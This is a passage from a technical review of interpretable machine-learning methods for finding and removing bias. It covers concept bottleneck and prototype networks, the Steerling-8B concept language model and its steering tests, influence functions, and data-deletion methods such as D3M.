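The cases also do not compare reading a model with simpler methods. A histogram would have shown that no pneumonia patient had a heart rate between 38 and 125. Chen and colleagues reply that such problems are hard to spot in raw data that contain many of them, and earlier users' failure to notice this one supports them. A model does help by ranking the oddities by their effect on the prediction. But these studies, like the project on New York's electrical grid, had no second team that searched the same data without a readable model.

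## Controlled experiments: models that decide through named concepts or examples

A separate curve for each feature suits a table with 46 columns. A photograph has thousands of pixels, none of which means much alone, so a readable model of images or text needs larger units. Developers have mostly tried named concepts, such as "bone spur", and examples taken from the training data. With either, a researcher can plant a fault in the data, let somebody edit the model, and measure whether the effect of the fault is gone. The case reports had no such check. The experiments are encouraging for small image classifiers, but the evidence on editing the largest model built this way, a language model, is much weaker.

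### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, placed a layer of named concepts in the middle of a neural network. The first part of the network, φ, turns the input x into concept values c. The second part, ψ, predicts the label y from those values alone:

x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

In one of their tasks the input is an X-ray of a knee, the concepts are signs that a radiologist would look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. Training needs the concept labels as well as the outcome for each record, and it minimises two losses together:

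L = L_label(ψ(φ(x)), y) + λ · L_concept(φ(x), c)

The first term penalises wrong severity predictions and the second penalises wrong concept values. The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get relative to the prediction.

If ψ is a weighted sum, a person can read it as easily as a points table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that severity = 0.5 + 1.2 × (bone spurs) + 0.8 × (narrowed joint). For one patient the network gives 0.9 for spurs and 0.2 for narrowing, so the predicted severity is 1.74. A radiologist decides that the supposed spur is a shadow and sets that value to 0, which lowers the prediction to 0.66. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the true concept labels, and the predictions improved.

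Such a correction fixes one patient's prediction but doesn't change the first part of the network, so the next X-ray with a similar shadow will produce the same mistake. Repeated corrections could still reveal a fault in the data. If radiologists keep overruling "bone spurs" on X-rays from one scanner, the concept detector has probably learned something about the scanner, as the hip-fracture networks did.

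Koh and colleagues also tested the models with a spurious cue. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, matching each species with one kind of background in training and changing the pairings for the test. The concept bottlenecks made fewer mistakes than an ordinary network. This may be because many species share a concept such as a black wing, so the background predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species. That protection would be weaker for a concept that occurs almost entirely within one group.

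The concept labels can also introduce bias of their own. If an employer's model used "confident manner" as a concept and recruiters supplied the labels, any prejudice in their judgements would enter the model under a neutral-sounding name.

### Concept leakage

A concept's value can carry information not indicated by its name. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, called concept leakage, in 2021. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender.

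For example, suppose a model scores job applications and its "sports" value runs from 0 to 1. Among applicants who mention a sport, the value is about 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. The second part of the model multiplies this value by 2, so men receive 1.8 points and women 1.4. Someone who reads a woman's result sees "sports: +1.4" and has no reason to be suspicious. The number is correct, since setting the value to zero would lower her score by 1.4, but the 0.4-point gap between her and a man with the same hobby has nothing to do with sport.

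Training can produce this unintentionally. If past recruiters favoured men, a little information about gender helps to predict their decisions, so the network can lower the label loss by passing it on. Doing so raises the concept loss, because the correct value for both applicants is 1. With the usual cross-entropy penalty, a value of 0.7 adds 0.36 to the concept loss and a value of 0.9 adds 0.11. If λ is small, the reduction in label loss can outweigh these penalties.

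Developers can train the concept detector separately, so that the label loss does not affect it. Madsen and colleagues note that Koh and colleagues did this and gave the second part of the network the true concept values during training. Developers can also round every concept value to 0 or 1, which removes the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 but may also discard useful detail. Neither remedy helps if the people who labelled the concepts recognised sport more readily in men's applications.

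Leakage also differs from an accurately named proxy. A concept named "netball" that records only netball would be a good guide to gender in many countries, but a reader could spot that from the name. To find leakage, an auditor has to test the concept's values, for instance by taking only applicants who mention a sport and checking whether the "sports" value predicts their gender. That test requires knowing the applicants' gender, which employers may not have recorded.

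### Prototype networks and forbidden patches

Prototype networks explain a decision by showing which pieces of training pictures it was based on. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known design, which divides a picture into a grid of patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. Each prototype is also a list of numbers, tied during training to a patch from a training picture of a particular class. To classify a picture of a bird, the network finds the patch closest to each prototype, converts the distance into a similarity score, and adds up the weighted scores for each species. A user can then see that the picture scored highly as a cardinal because one patch resembled the crest of a particular cardinal in the training data.

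A spurious cue may show up as a prototype that no expert would accept, such as a patch of sky or a hospital's marker on an X-ray. Setting that prototype's weight to zero removes it from the sum. After retraining, however, another prototype may represent the same cue, because the cue still helps predict the training labels.

Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues dealt with this in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2023) by storing the rejected patches. A person reviews the prototypes and marks some as forbidden and others as worth keeping. Retraining then adds a penalty that grows with the greatest similarity between any of a class's prototypes and any patch forbidden for that class. Because the penalty covers all of the class's prototypes, the cue cannot simply move from one to another. A second term rewards the network for staying close to the patches the person approved.

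In one experiment, the researchers planted coloured squares in training photographs of some bird species and tested the network on photographs without them. Their method outperformed earlier debugging methods with a fraction of the annotation effort, because one mark on a prototype applies to every training picture that contains the cue. Earlier methods needed somebody to outline the relevant area in many pictures. Laypeople in an online experiment could also supply usable feedback, which suggests that the task doesn't need a machine-learning expert.

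A coloured square, though, is one of the easiest cues for a person to reject, because it sits in one place and is clearly irrelevant. Skin colour in a photograph of a face is spread over most of the patches, including those with legitimate information, so there may be no single patch to forbid. The network's measure of similarity can also differ from the viewer's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that image compression, which people hardly notice, can change which patches a prototype network treats as similar. A person might therefore approve a prototype because it shows a beak when the network is matching something else.

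Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM, a 2026 design by Ley and colleagues that forms each prediction from a few prototypes, each anchored to a group of similar training examples. PRISM retrieves those examples roughly 500 times faster than methods based on influence functions, which estimate a record's causal contribution, and uses the same amount of memory. This speed makes it practical to inspect more examples, but it does not show that forbidding one of them removes a bias.

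### Labelling the text for Steerling-8B

In February 2026, the American company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck and about 8 billion parameters. A language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could fill a position in a text, and produces text by choosing among the high-scoring tokens.

A bottleneck needs concept labels, and no group of people could label more than a trillion tokens by hand, so Madsen and colleagues used other language models. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and one language model described each passage with free-form tags. This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 as incoherent. A language model named the remaining clusters, and a further step merged those with nearly the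 same meaning, leaving about 33,600 concepts for the subject of a text. The team added fixed lists of about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups and 8 safety-related categories, for a total of 33,732. They then trained a smaller model to assign these labels and ran it on 11 billion passages.

The smaller model's labels were somewhat worse than the original ones. An automated judge rated how relevant each concept was to its passage from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present. The original labels averaged 3.50, and the smaller model's labels, on passages it had not seen, averaged 2.94.

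The team tested whether the concepts meant anything to people by showing nine annotators word lists for 100 concepts. Each list contained words that were unusually common in passages with that concept. The annotators recognised an idea in the list in 55 per cent of responses and rated it incoherent in 17 per cent. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, people rated several candidate names for each list without knowing who or what had written them. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by other people, and both did much better than the names of neighbouring concepts. This is decent evidence that the names suit the word lists, but it doesn't exclude leakage, since the "sports" concept would also have a sensible word list.

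Language models produced almost all of these labels, so their own biases may have entered the concepts before Steerling-8B's training began. If the tagging model applied "leadership" more readily to passages about men, for example, the concept would have the same bias. The 38 demographic labels also mark only that a passage refers to a group, so they don't distinguish a respectful biography of a woman from an insult to women.

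### The three parts of each score

No list of concepts covers everything in a text. At each position, an ordinary language model summarises the context as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and computes the token scores from it. Steerling-8B first splits this hidden state into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂ = Σ k_i K_i, is a weighted sum of the 33,732 known concepts, which have names. Each concept i has a direction K_i and a weight k_i between 0 and 1 that measures how active it is. The second part, û, is a similar sum over about 100,000 unknown concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. The residual ε is the remainder, h − k̂ − û.

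The score of a token y is then

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is a fixed list of numbers for that token and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A single known concept contributes k_i(K_i·W_y). As in an additive model, the contributions sum exactly to the score. Later in training the team limited the sums to the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones at each position, so that a reader faces at most 160 contributions and a residual.

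Suppose the model has to continue the sentence "The nurse said that". The table gives invented contributions to the scores of two possible next words.

| Part of the score | "she" | "he" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "nursing" | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Known concept "women" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Other known concepts | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Unknown concepts | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
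| Total | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

A difference of 2.0 makes "she" e^2.0, or about 7.4, times as likely as "he". An engineer who wants to remove the stereotype would probably start by deleting the contribution of "women". That reduces the difference to 1.5, which still makes "she" about 4.5 times as likely. The rest of the stereotype comes from "nursing", which has leaked, and from the unknown concepts. Deleting "nursing" as well would bring the ratio down to about 2, but the model would lose its ability to write about nurses.

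The three parts of the split add up exactly because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant residual would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that had no residual. In the later experiments, a model trained without a residual lost enough capability that the team kept the residual. They switch it off at random during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

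To measure how much passes through the concepts, they take the absolute size of each of the three parts of a token's score and compute the share of the first two:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The average share was 85.1 per cent after the main training run, 87.6 per cent after a second stage and 89.3 per cent after training to follow instructions. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks, which supports the view that the residual contributes little to the model's performance.

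These percentages combine known and unknown concepts, so they do not measure the share that passes through concepts people had named in advance. In the invented table, for example, the combined share for "she" is 3.8/4.2, or 90 per cent, but the share for known concepts alone is 2.3/4.2, or 55 per cent.

The unknown concepts get names only afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains that the company looks at the tokens whose scores a concept raises most and has a label written to fit them. Some of these concepts are quite specific, such as British spelling or the word "you" in six languages. An automated judge rated both kinds of concept as mostly uncontroversial. This is weak evidence that they are free of social bias, because a concept that favours "she" after "nurse" could still have inoffensive top tokens.

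### How the training tries to keep concepts clean

Four losses train the model. One is the ordinary penalty for predicting the wrong tokens. The concept loss compares the known concepts with the labels, which apply to whole passages. It treats a concept as present in a passage if the concept is active for at least one token, with probability

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

where p1 to pn are the concept's values at the tokens. For three tokens with values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. A third loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones leave out. The fourth, the independence loss, penalises correlation between the two groups, so that the unknown concepts do not become copies of the known ones.

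The team also used Koh and colleagues' protection against leakage. Early in training, they replaced the model's own concept values with the correct ones, which stops the token loss from pushing extra information into the concept values. They then withdrew the correct values in stages, and by the end of the second stage the model relied entirely on its own. The model has to work this way in use, when nobody supplies labels, but the final part of training therefore had less protection against leakage.

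The independence measure, where lower is better, also got worse at the end. It fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in the second stage, then rose to 2.863 after training to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues take this rise as a sign of more overlap between known and unknown concepts. With such overlap, suppressing a named concept to remove a bias may leave much of the same information in an unnamed one. The measure detects only linear correlation, so it could miss more complicated overlap.

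Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that in smaller versions of the model, all four of the company's measures of interpretability improved as the computing budget grew. This addresses a common worry that larger models must be harder to interpret. None of the measures compares how the model treats different groups of people.

### Similar documents and documents that caused the output

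Steerling-8B also comes with a search tool that links a generated passage to training documents. The team stored a numerical summary of each of the 11 billion training passages when the smaller labelling model processed them. To trace an output, the tool converts Steerling-8B's internal state into the same kind of summary and retrieves the training passages whose summaries are closest.

Madsen and colleagues describe this as similarity and expressly do not claim that the retrieved passages influenced the output. The company's posts, however, use causal language. Its release announcement mentions the training data that "drove the output", and in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs promises to trace a generation to the "specific training documents that shaped it".

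The examples in that second post show why the difference matters. For a sentence about Barack Obama as the 44th president, the tool returned pages about Abraham Lincoln, and it is hard to see how the model could have learned from them that Obama was the 44th. For a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, one result was the opening of an article called "Changing culture through language".

Using such results as a list of documents to delete could do harm. Suppose the model writes that nurses are women. The most similar passages may well include an essay that criticises this stereotype, since it discusses the same subject in the same words, and deleting that essay could make the stereotype stronger. The actual cause may be millions of ordinary sentences that call a nurse "she", none of them similar enough to the output to rank near the top.

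The search tool is still useful for deciding where to look. A cluster of retrieved passages from one toxic forum would be worth reading, however much or little it influenced the model. To show that the forum caused the behaviour, someone would have to retrain the model without it and compare the results. The main training run took about 21 days on 320 processors, which is too long to repeat for every suspicion.

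### Steering the model

Steering, which means editing a concept while the model is running, needs no retraining. Guide Labs tested it on prompts that invite harmful answers about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects. Without steering, 80 per cent of the prompts produced a harmful answer. The rate fell to 29 per cent when the company suppressed some concepts and copied in the pattern of concept values that goes with "I cannot help with that". Guide Labs reports that this was a larger improvement than another model gained from training on 10,000 corrective examples.

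The result shows that concept values can change what the model writes. But the rate counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused every request would score zero. Copying in a refusal also does not identify which concept was at fault. Someone repairing a biased hiring tool needs it to keep assessing applicants, but without the bias.

The technical paper makes more modest claims about steering. Madsen and colleagues tried to make the model write about each of 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding the concept's direction to the hidden states. An automated judge scored the texts from 0 to 2 on both how strongly the concept appeared and quality. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, compared with 0.91 and 1.59 for naming the concept in the prompt. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the intervention. The researchers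 traced this to the fact that training had not included such interventions, and added some in the second stage. The steering scores then rose to 1.25 and 1.06.

Removing a concept, unlike adding one, caused a separate problem. When the researchers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", the scores of unrelated words such as "breakpoints" went up, because the concept had been lowering them. They now subtract a concept only from the words whose scores it raises.

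### An independent test on medical triage

In the most informative outside test, *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Steerling-8B to identify which of 400 short patient cases needed urgent action. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous. A physician wrote half of the 400 for the study, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

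The researchers steered the model on all 400 cases, but they report corrected misses and lost detections only for the 200 written ones. Before steering, the model had detected 47 hazards in those cases and missed 85. For each case, the researchers selected the 20 concepts whose values differed most between detected and missed hazards of the same type, leaving that case out of the calculation. They set these concepts to fixed values from 0 to 1 and ran the model again. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen concepts.

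| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard concepts | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

The difference between the two rows was not statistically significant (p = 0.84). The hazard row is the best result for fixed values. It came from switching the hazard concepts off, which is odd if they represent recognizing hazards. Setting them to high values typical of successful detections did about as well, with 19 corrections and 24 broken detections.

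Basu and colleagues suggest that the concepts contribute very little to the model's output, because 99.92 per cent of the concept values were below 0.01. That inference seems doubtful. The design allows at most 32 known concepts to be active at any position, so nearly all the values would be close to zero even if the active ones largely determined the output. The remaining 0.08 per cent of the 33,732 concepts is about 27, which is close to that limit.

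A simpler explanation is that the model could hardly do the task even before steering. Over all 400 cases, it flagged 35 per cent of the hazards and 30 per cent of the harmless cases. The steered answers were also only weakly related to the original ones. After the random intervention, the model flagged 31 per cent of the hazards it had previously missed and 38 per cent of those it had previously detected. If almost any intervention changes the answers this much, the model may have had little triage ability for steering to correct. The model that Guide Labs released in February was also a base model, not trained to follow instructions, so it was poorly suited to a triage prompt.

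Other details make it risky to generalise from the failure. The researchers overwrote concept values directly, whereas the steering in the technical paper adds a direction to the hidden states over several layers. They describe all the concepts as medical, but medicine accounts for only 8 per cent of the library. They also used a keyword search to decide whether an answer had detected a hazard. For a second, opaque model in the study, a better keyword search raised the measured detection rate from 45 to 73 per cent, though they note that such errors affect steered and unsteered answers alike.

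That opaque model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the study's best result. The researchers computed the difference between its average internal states on detected and missed hazards, then added a large multiple of that difference while the model was answering. This corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and reversed only 4 of 65 correct detections. The two models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, and the study lacks a random control at the same strength. Still, Steerling-8B's named concepts gave no visible advantage in correcting its errors.

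### The missing test of social bias

The triage study examined clinical errors such as missed drug interactions, which are a different kind of failure from stereotypes, and it did not compare patients by sex or ethnic origin. Guide Labs' own experiments concern harmful requests and topic control. The company's recent blog posts, up to the end of October 2026, cover subjects such as scaling, software and cell editing. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that measures the removal of a social bias from Steerling-8B.

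The company does have such uses in mind. poweredbyai.app's *Guide Labs debuts a new kind of interpretable LLM* gives the example of a model that assesses loan applicants on their financial records but not their race. Suppressing a concept for references to race would be a first step, but it would leave every proxy for race in place. The heart-screening team found this problem when they deleted the terms for sex from their model and a gap between women and men remained.

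A convincing test would start with pairs of loan applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's ethnic origin, such as names, and measure the gap in the model's recommendations. The testers would then suppress the concepts they thought responsible and measure the gap again, along with the accuracy for each group. They would also need to compare the results with those from suppressing random concepts and from simply telling the model in the prompt to ignore ethnic origin. The random control revealed the problem in the triage study, where 17 corrected hazards might otherwise have looked like a modest success.

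## Controlled experiments: tracing a bias to training records and removing them

Suppressing a concept in a language model leaves the records it was learned from in the training data, so the next model will probably learn it again. Training-data attribution can help find those records by measuring how a fairness metric would change if one record were left out and the model retrained. Doing this exactly for 50,000 records would take 50,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the change instead. These estimates work well for finding planted label errors in small models, and deleting records based on them has raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 9 to 44 percentage points. The estimates are less reliable in large networks, and most of the methods need some trusted labels.

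### Deriving the influence function

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and θ̂ for the values that minimise the average loss over the n training records z1 to zn:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ)

Instead of deleting record j outright, give it a small extra weight ε and minimise R(θ) + ε L(z_j, θ). Setting ε to −1/n cancels the record's term in the average, which amounts to deleting it. At the new minimum θ_ε the slope is zero:

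∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z_j, θ_ε) = 0

The symbol ∇ means the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. If ε is small, θ_ε lies close to θ̂, where ∇R is zero. Near that point ∇R(θ_ε) is approximately H(θ_ε − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R. Substituting this gives

θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z_j, θ̂)

Now let M(θ) be the fairness measure. For a small step, M changes by its own gradient times the change in the parameters. With ε = −1/n, the effect of leaving out record j is

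M(without j) − M(with j) ≈ (1/n) ∇M(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_j, θ̂)

The last factor, ∇L, is how strongly record j pulls on each parameter. The pull is weak if the model already fits the record well. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters. Where the average loss curves steeply, the same pull moves a parameter less because the other records hold it in place. The first factor, ∇M, is how much the fairness measure changes with each parameter. A badly mislabelled record can therefore have no effect on fairness if it moves only parameters that the measure doesn't depend on.

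Earlier work applied this formula to the loss on a single test record. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a measure for a whole group instead. That measure has to change smoothly with the model's parameters. An ordinary false positive rate counts the people above a threshold, so a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged, and its gradient is zero. The paper replaces it with the average predicted probability among people whose true label is negative.

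### An example with four records

Suppose the benefits office predicts a claimant's overpayment, in hundreds of euros, as θ times the number of times her income changed. It has four past claims, and in claim 3 a clerk typed 700 euros instead of 200.

| Claim | Income changes | Recorded overpayment | Estimated effect on the gap of leaving it out | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | €100 | +€3 | +€3 |
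| 2 | 2 | €200 | +€13 | +€15 |
| 3 | 2 | €700 | −€67 | −€80 |
| 4 | 4 | €400 | +€51 | +€142 |

With the loss ½(y − θx)², the best θ is 35/25, or 1.4. Suppose claimants in group A average 3.5 income changes and those in group B average 1.5. The gap between their average predictions is 2θ, or 280 euros, so ∇M is 2. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 6.25. For claim 3, the gradient of the loss is −2 × (7 − 2.8), or −8.4. The estimated change in the gap is ¼ × 2 × (1/6.25) × (−8.4) = −0.672, so leaving out the claim should narrow the gap by about 67 euros. Retraining without it narrows the gap by 80 euros.

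The method picks out the right claim and gets all four signs right, but its estimate for claim 4 is far too small. This is because the formula uses a Hessian that still includes claim 4, which contributes 16 of the 25 units in the sum of x². A single record rarely matters this much in a table with thousands of records, but it can if it belongs to a group with only a handful of records, and auditors often worry about such groups.

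Somebody has to check the file to learn that claim 3 is a typing error, because the numbers would be identical if the claimant really had received 700 euros too much. In that case, deleting her record would make the gap look smaller by hiding a real overpayment.

### Why deep networks are harder

The derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point, that training reached it and that the curvature there is positive in every direction. A logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters meets these conditions. A deep network's loss has many low points, and developers often stop training early. Its loss surface is also flat or curves downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. Retraining is partly random, so two runs on the same records produce different networks, and the difference between runs may exceed the effect of any one record.

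The Hessian's size is a further obstacle. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) used an image network with 11 million parameters, which is small by current standards, yet the network's full Hessian would have about 121 trillion entries. Researchers therefore keep only the Hessian's diagonal or the part for the network's last layer, or they approximate the product of H⁻¹ with a gradient without writing out H. Each shortcut discards information about how parameters interact.

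Tests on language models have given mixed results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of the settings they tried. They partly blame the approximations. Their more basic objection is that a change in a language model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared attribution methods on tasks that included filtering out toxic and biased training text. No method was best on every task, and simpler ones were competitive.

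### Finding wrong labels

*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) describes a method that starts with a few trusted records, whose labels an expert has checked. It looks for the smallest set of label changes after which a retrained model gets those records right. Zhang, Zhu and Wright tested it on German loan data, where earlier work had suggested a bias against applicants aged 25 or younger. With 40 trusted records, the method found the 96 wrong labels among 340 more precisely than influence functions did. A label counted as wrong if it disagreed with a model trained only on older applicants, so the test assumed that the bank had judged older applicants correctly. The paper also cautions that systematic errors are much harder to find than isolated ones, because the data look consistent. If every label in a group is wrong in the same way, the group has no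 correct record to contradict the wrong ones.

Adebayo and colleagues studied how label errors affect a fairness audit. They took a finished model, flipped up to 30 per cent of the test labels at random and recalculated its calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. On an income task, flipping 10 per cent of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20 per cent. The smallest group in each data set was affected more than the largest. Flipping 5 per cent of the training labels was enough to cause significant changes for the smallest groups. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels protected the larger group up to an error rate of about 25 per cent, but the smaller group was still affected even at low rates.

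They then ranked training records by estimated influence on calibration and checked how many of the top 50 had flipped labels. Their ranking was 10 to 40 per cent better than the alternatives. Ranking records by the model's own loss worked badly, perhaps because a flexible model can memorise a wrong label and then show no error on it.

In a further experiment they flipped 20 per cent of the labels, then reversed the labels of the top-ranked 20 per cent of records and briefly continued training. Calibration improved for every group, and most for the smallest. They also give a theorem that such relabelling cannot worsen a group's calibration error. But the theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which deep networks lack, and it applies to the same test records used to choose what to relabel.

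Random flips imitate prejudice poorly because they do not depend on who the person is. Jørgensen and colleagues came a little closer by corrupting only one class. They took about 11,800 handwritten fours and nines and relabelled 20 per cent of the nines as fours. After training a small network on this data, they calculated each training image's average influence on the test images that the network got wrong. At one threshold, this measure caught almost 90 per cent of the relabelled nines and only 0.40 per cent of the other images, or roughly 1,070 real errors and 40 false alarms.

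They repeated the experiment on CheXpert, a collection of real chest X-rays, and again planted the errors, changing 20 per cent of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative. Mislabelled X-rays still tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled ones also scored high. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this significant because it exceeds the 20 per cent error rate. But that rate applies only to the positive labels. The two classes are fairly balanced, so the rate for the whole training set would be nearer 10 per cent. Even at that lower rate, ten images drawn at random would include three or more mislabelled ones about 7 per cent of the time, so this example proves little on its own.

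They suggest that the network may not have learned the X-rays well, and that using only the last layer's Hessian may have made the scores less reliable. Neither experiment planted errors by sex or ethnic origin. If doctors had missed effusions mainly in women, in both the training and test data, some of the network's apparent mistakes on the test set would be cases where it correctly found an effusion the doctors had missed. Ranking training images by their influence on those cases would then point to the wrong records.

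### Removing records behind unequal treatment

*Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy* (Verma, Ernst and Just, 2021) describes a way to find biased training records without trusted labels. The researchers generate pairs of invented people who are identical except for a protected attribute such as race, and find the pairs for which the model's predictions differ. They assume that the less confident prediction in each of these pairs is the unfair one. They then rank the training records by their influence on the presumed unfair predictions, delete the top 1 per cent, retrain the model and repeat until the share of pairs with different predictions stops falling.

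Verma and colleagues illustrate the method with seven invented loan decisions. A model trained on all seven treated 26 per cent of the pairs unequally. The top-ranked record was a Black applicant with a high income whom the bank had refused, and deleting it reduced the share to 0.14 per cent. The second-ranked record was a Black applicant with a high income who got the loan, and deleting that one too raised the share to 16 per cent. They describe their ranking as running from the most biased record to the least, but it put a good decision second because a record can influence an unfair prediction without being unfair itself. Only the retraining step kept the method from deleting that record.

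On six real data sets, the best models trained after such deletions treated no pairs unequally. Deleting the protected attribute's column had the same result, which is guaranteed if the two people in a pair differ only in that attribute. When the researchers also let the pairs differ by up to 10 per cent in numerical features, the average share of unequal pairs was 5.6 per cent with ordinary training, 1.2 per cent without the column and 0.65 per cent with their method.

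Average accuracy also rose, from 81 to 87 per cent in the first comparison, but the gain is hard to interpret because the researchers measured it on test data from which their own method had removed the records it classed as unfair. They have a reasonable argument for cleaning the test data, since nobody wants a model that reproduces biased decisions. But to show that the cleaning had kept the right decisions, they would have needed to check those decisions independently of the method being tested.

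### Datamodels and D3M

A datamodel predicts a trained model's output directly from the list of records used to train it. For a test record z, it gives each training record i a number τ_i(z) and adds up the numbers of the records in the training set D:

predicted output for z = Σ τ_i(z), summed over the records i in D

The output here is the log odds the model assigns to the correct answer. A negative τ_i(z) means training on record i makes the model worse on z. The sum is like an additive model, except that each term corresponds to a training record instead of a feature.

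Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues used this to build D3M (Data Debiasing with Datamodels) in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024). They estimate the τ values with an existing method, TRAK. TRAK takes the gradient of the network's output for each record, compresses it by random projection and treats the network as a linear model of the compressed gradients. The effect of leaving a record out of such a model has a known formula. They average the results over 100 rounds of training to reduce the effect of chance.

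D3M then averages the τ values over the validation records of each group g, and combines the groups into one score for each training record:

A_i = Σ w_g τ_i(g), where w_g = exp(ℓ_g) / Σ exp(ℓ_h)

The loss ℓ_g measures how badly the model does on group g, so groups with worse results get more weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 1.2 for old women and 0.2 for old men. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. A photograph that lowers the output for old women by 0.03 and raises it for old men by 0.05 has a score of −0.0085. D3M deletes every record with a negative score, so it deletes this photograph even though it helps the men more than it harms the women. It then retrains the model on the remaining records.

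The team tested D3M on four tasks in which the label correlates with a spurious cue. Two use photographs of celebrities. Networks predict whether the person is young in one and blond in the other, and the cue in both is the person's sex. In the third task, networks classify birds as land birds or water birds, and the cue is the background. In the fourth, MultiNLI, they predict whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue is a negation such as "not". The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

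| Method | Group labels needed | Age | Blond | Birds | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| D3M without group labels | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Refitting the last layer | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| Reweighting groups | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
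| Deleting at random until groups are equal | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Training for the worst group | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M does about as well as methods that need a group label for every person, and it deletes less data. The researchers set up the age data to contain 40,000 photographs of old men and young women and 10,000 of young men and old women. Equalising the groups meant deleting 30,000 photographs, whereas D3M deleted about 10,000 and raised the average accuracy across the four groups from 78.0 to 81.1 per cent.

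Many of the most harmful photographs had wrong labels. Some people labelled young with grey hair, for instance, were platinum blond. The team also tried deleting all the photographs in five categories with bad average scores, such as "young with grey hair" and "old with stubble". Worst-group accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent, a gain about three fifths as large as that from choosing photographs one by one. Short descriptions that people can check captured a good part of the problem, but deleting a whole category also discards its correctly labelled photographs.

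AUTO-D3M, the variant that works without group labels, tabulates the τ values for all validation records and finds the main direction in which they vary. Records at one end of that direction depend on different training data from the rest, so the method treats them as a group. On ImageNet, it separated photographs of tench (a freshwater fish) with a person in them from those without. For the sentence task, the researchers chose the direction by inspection because it captured negation, so that result needed a person who already knew the bias. Zewe reports for MIT in *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy* that finding an unknown bias this way would require intuition about which groups to look for.

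### Deleting, relabelling, reweighting or collecting more

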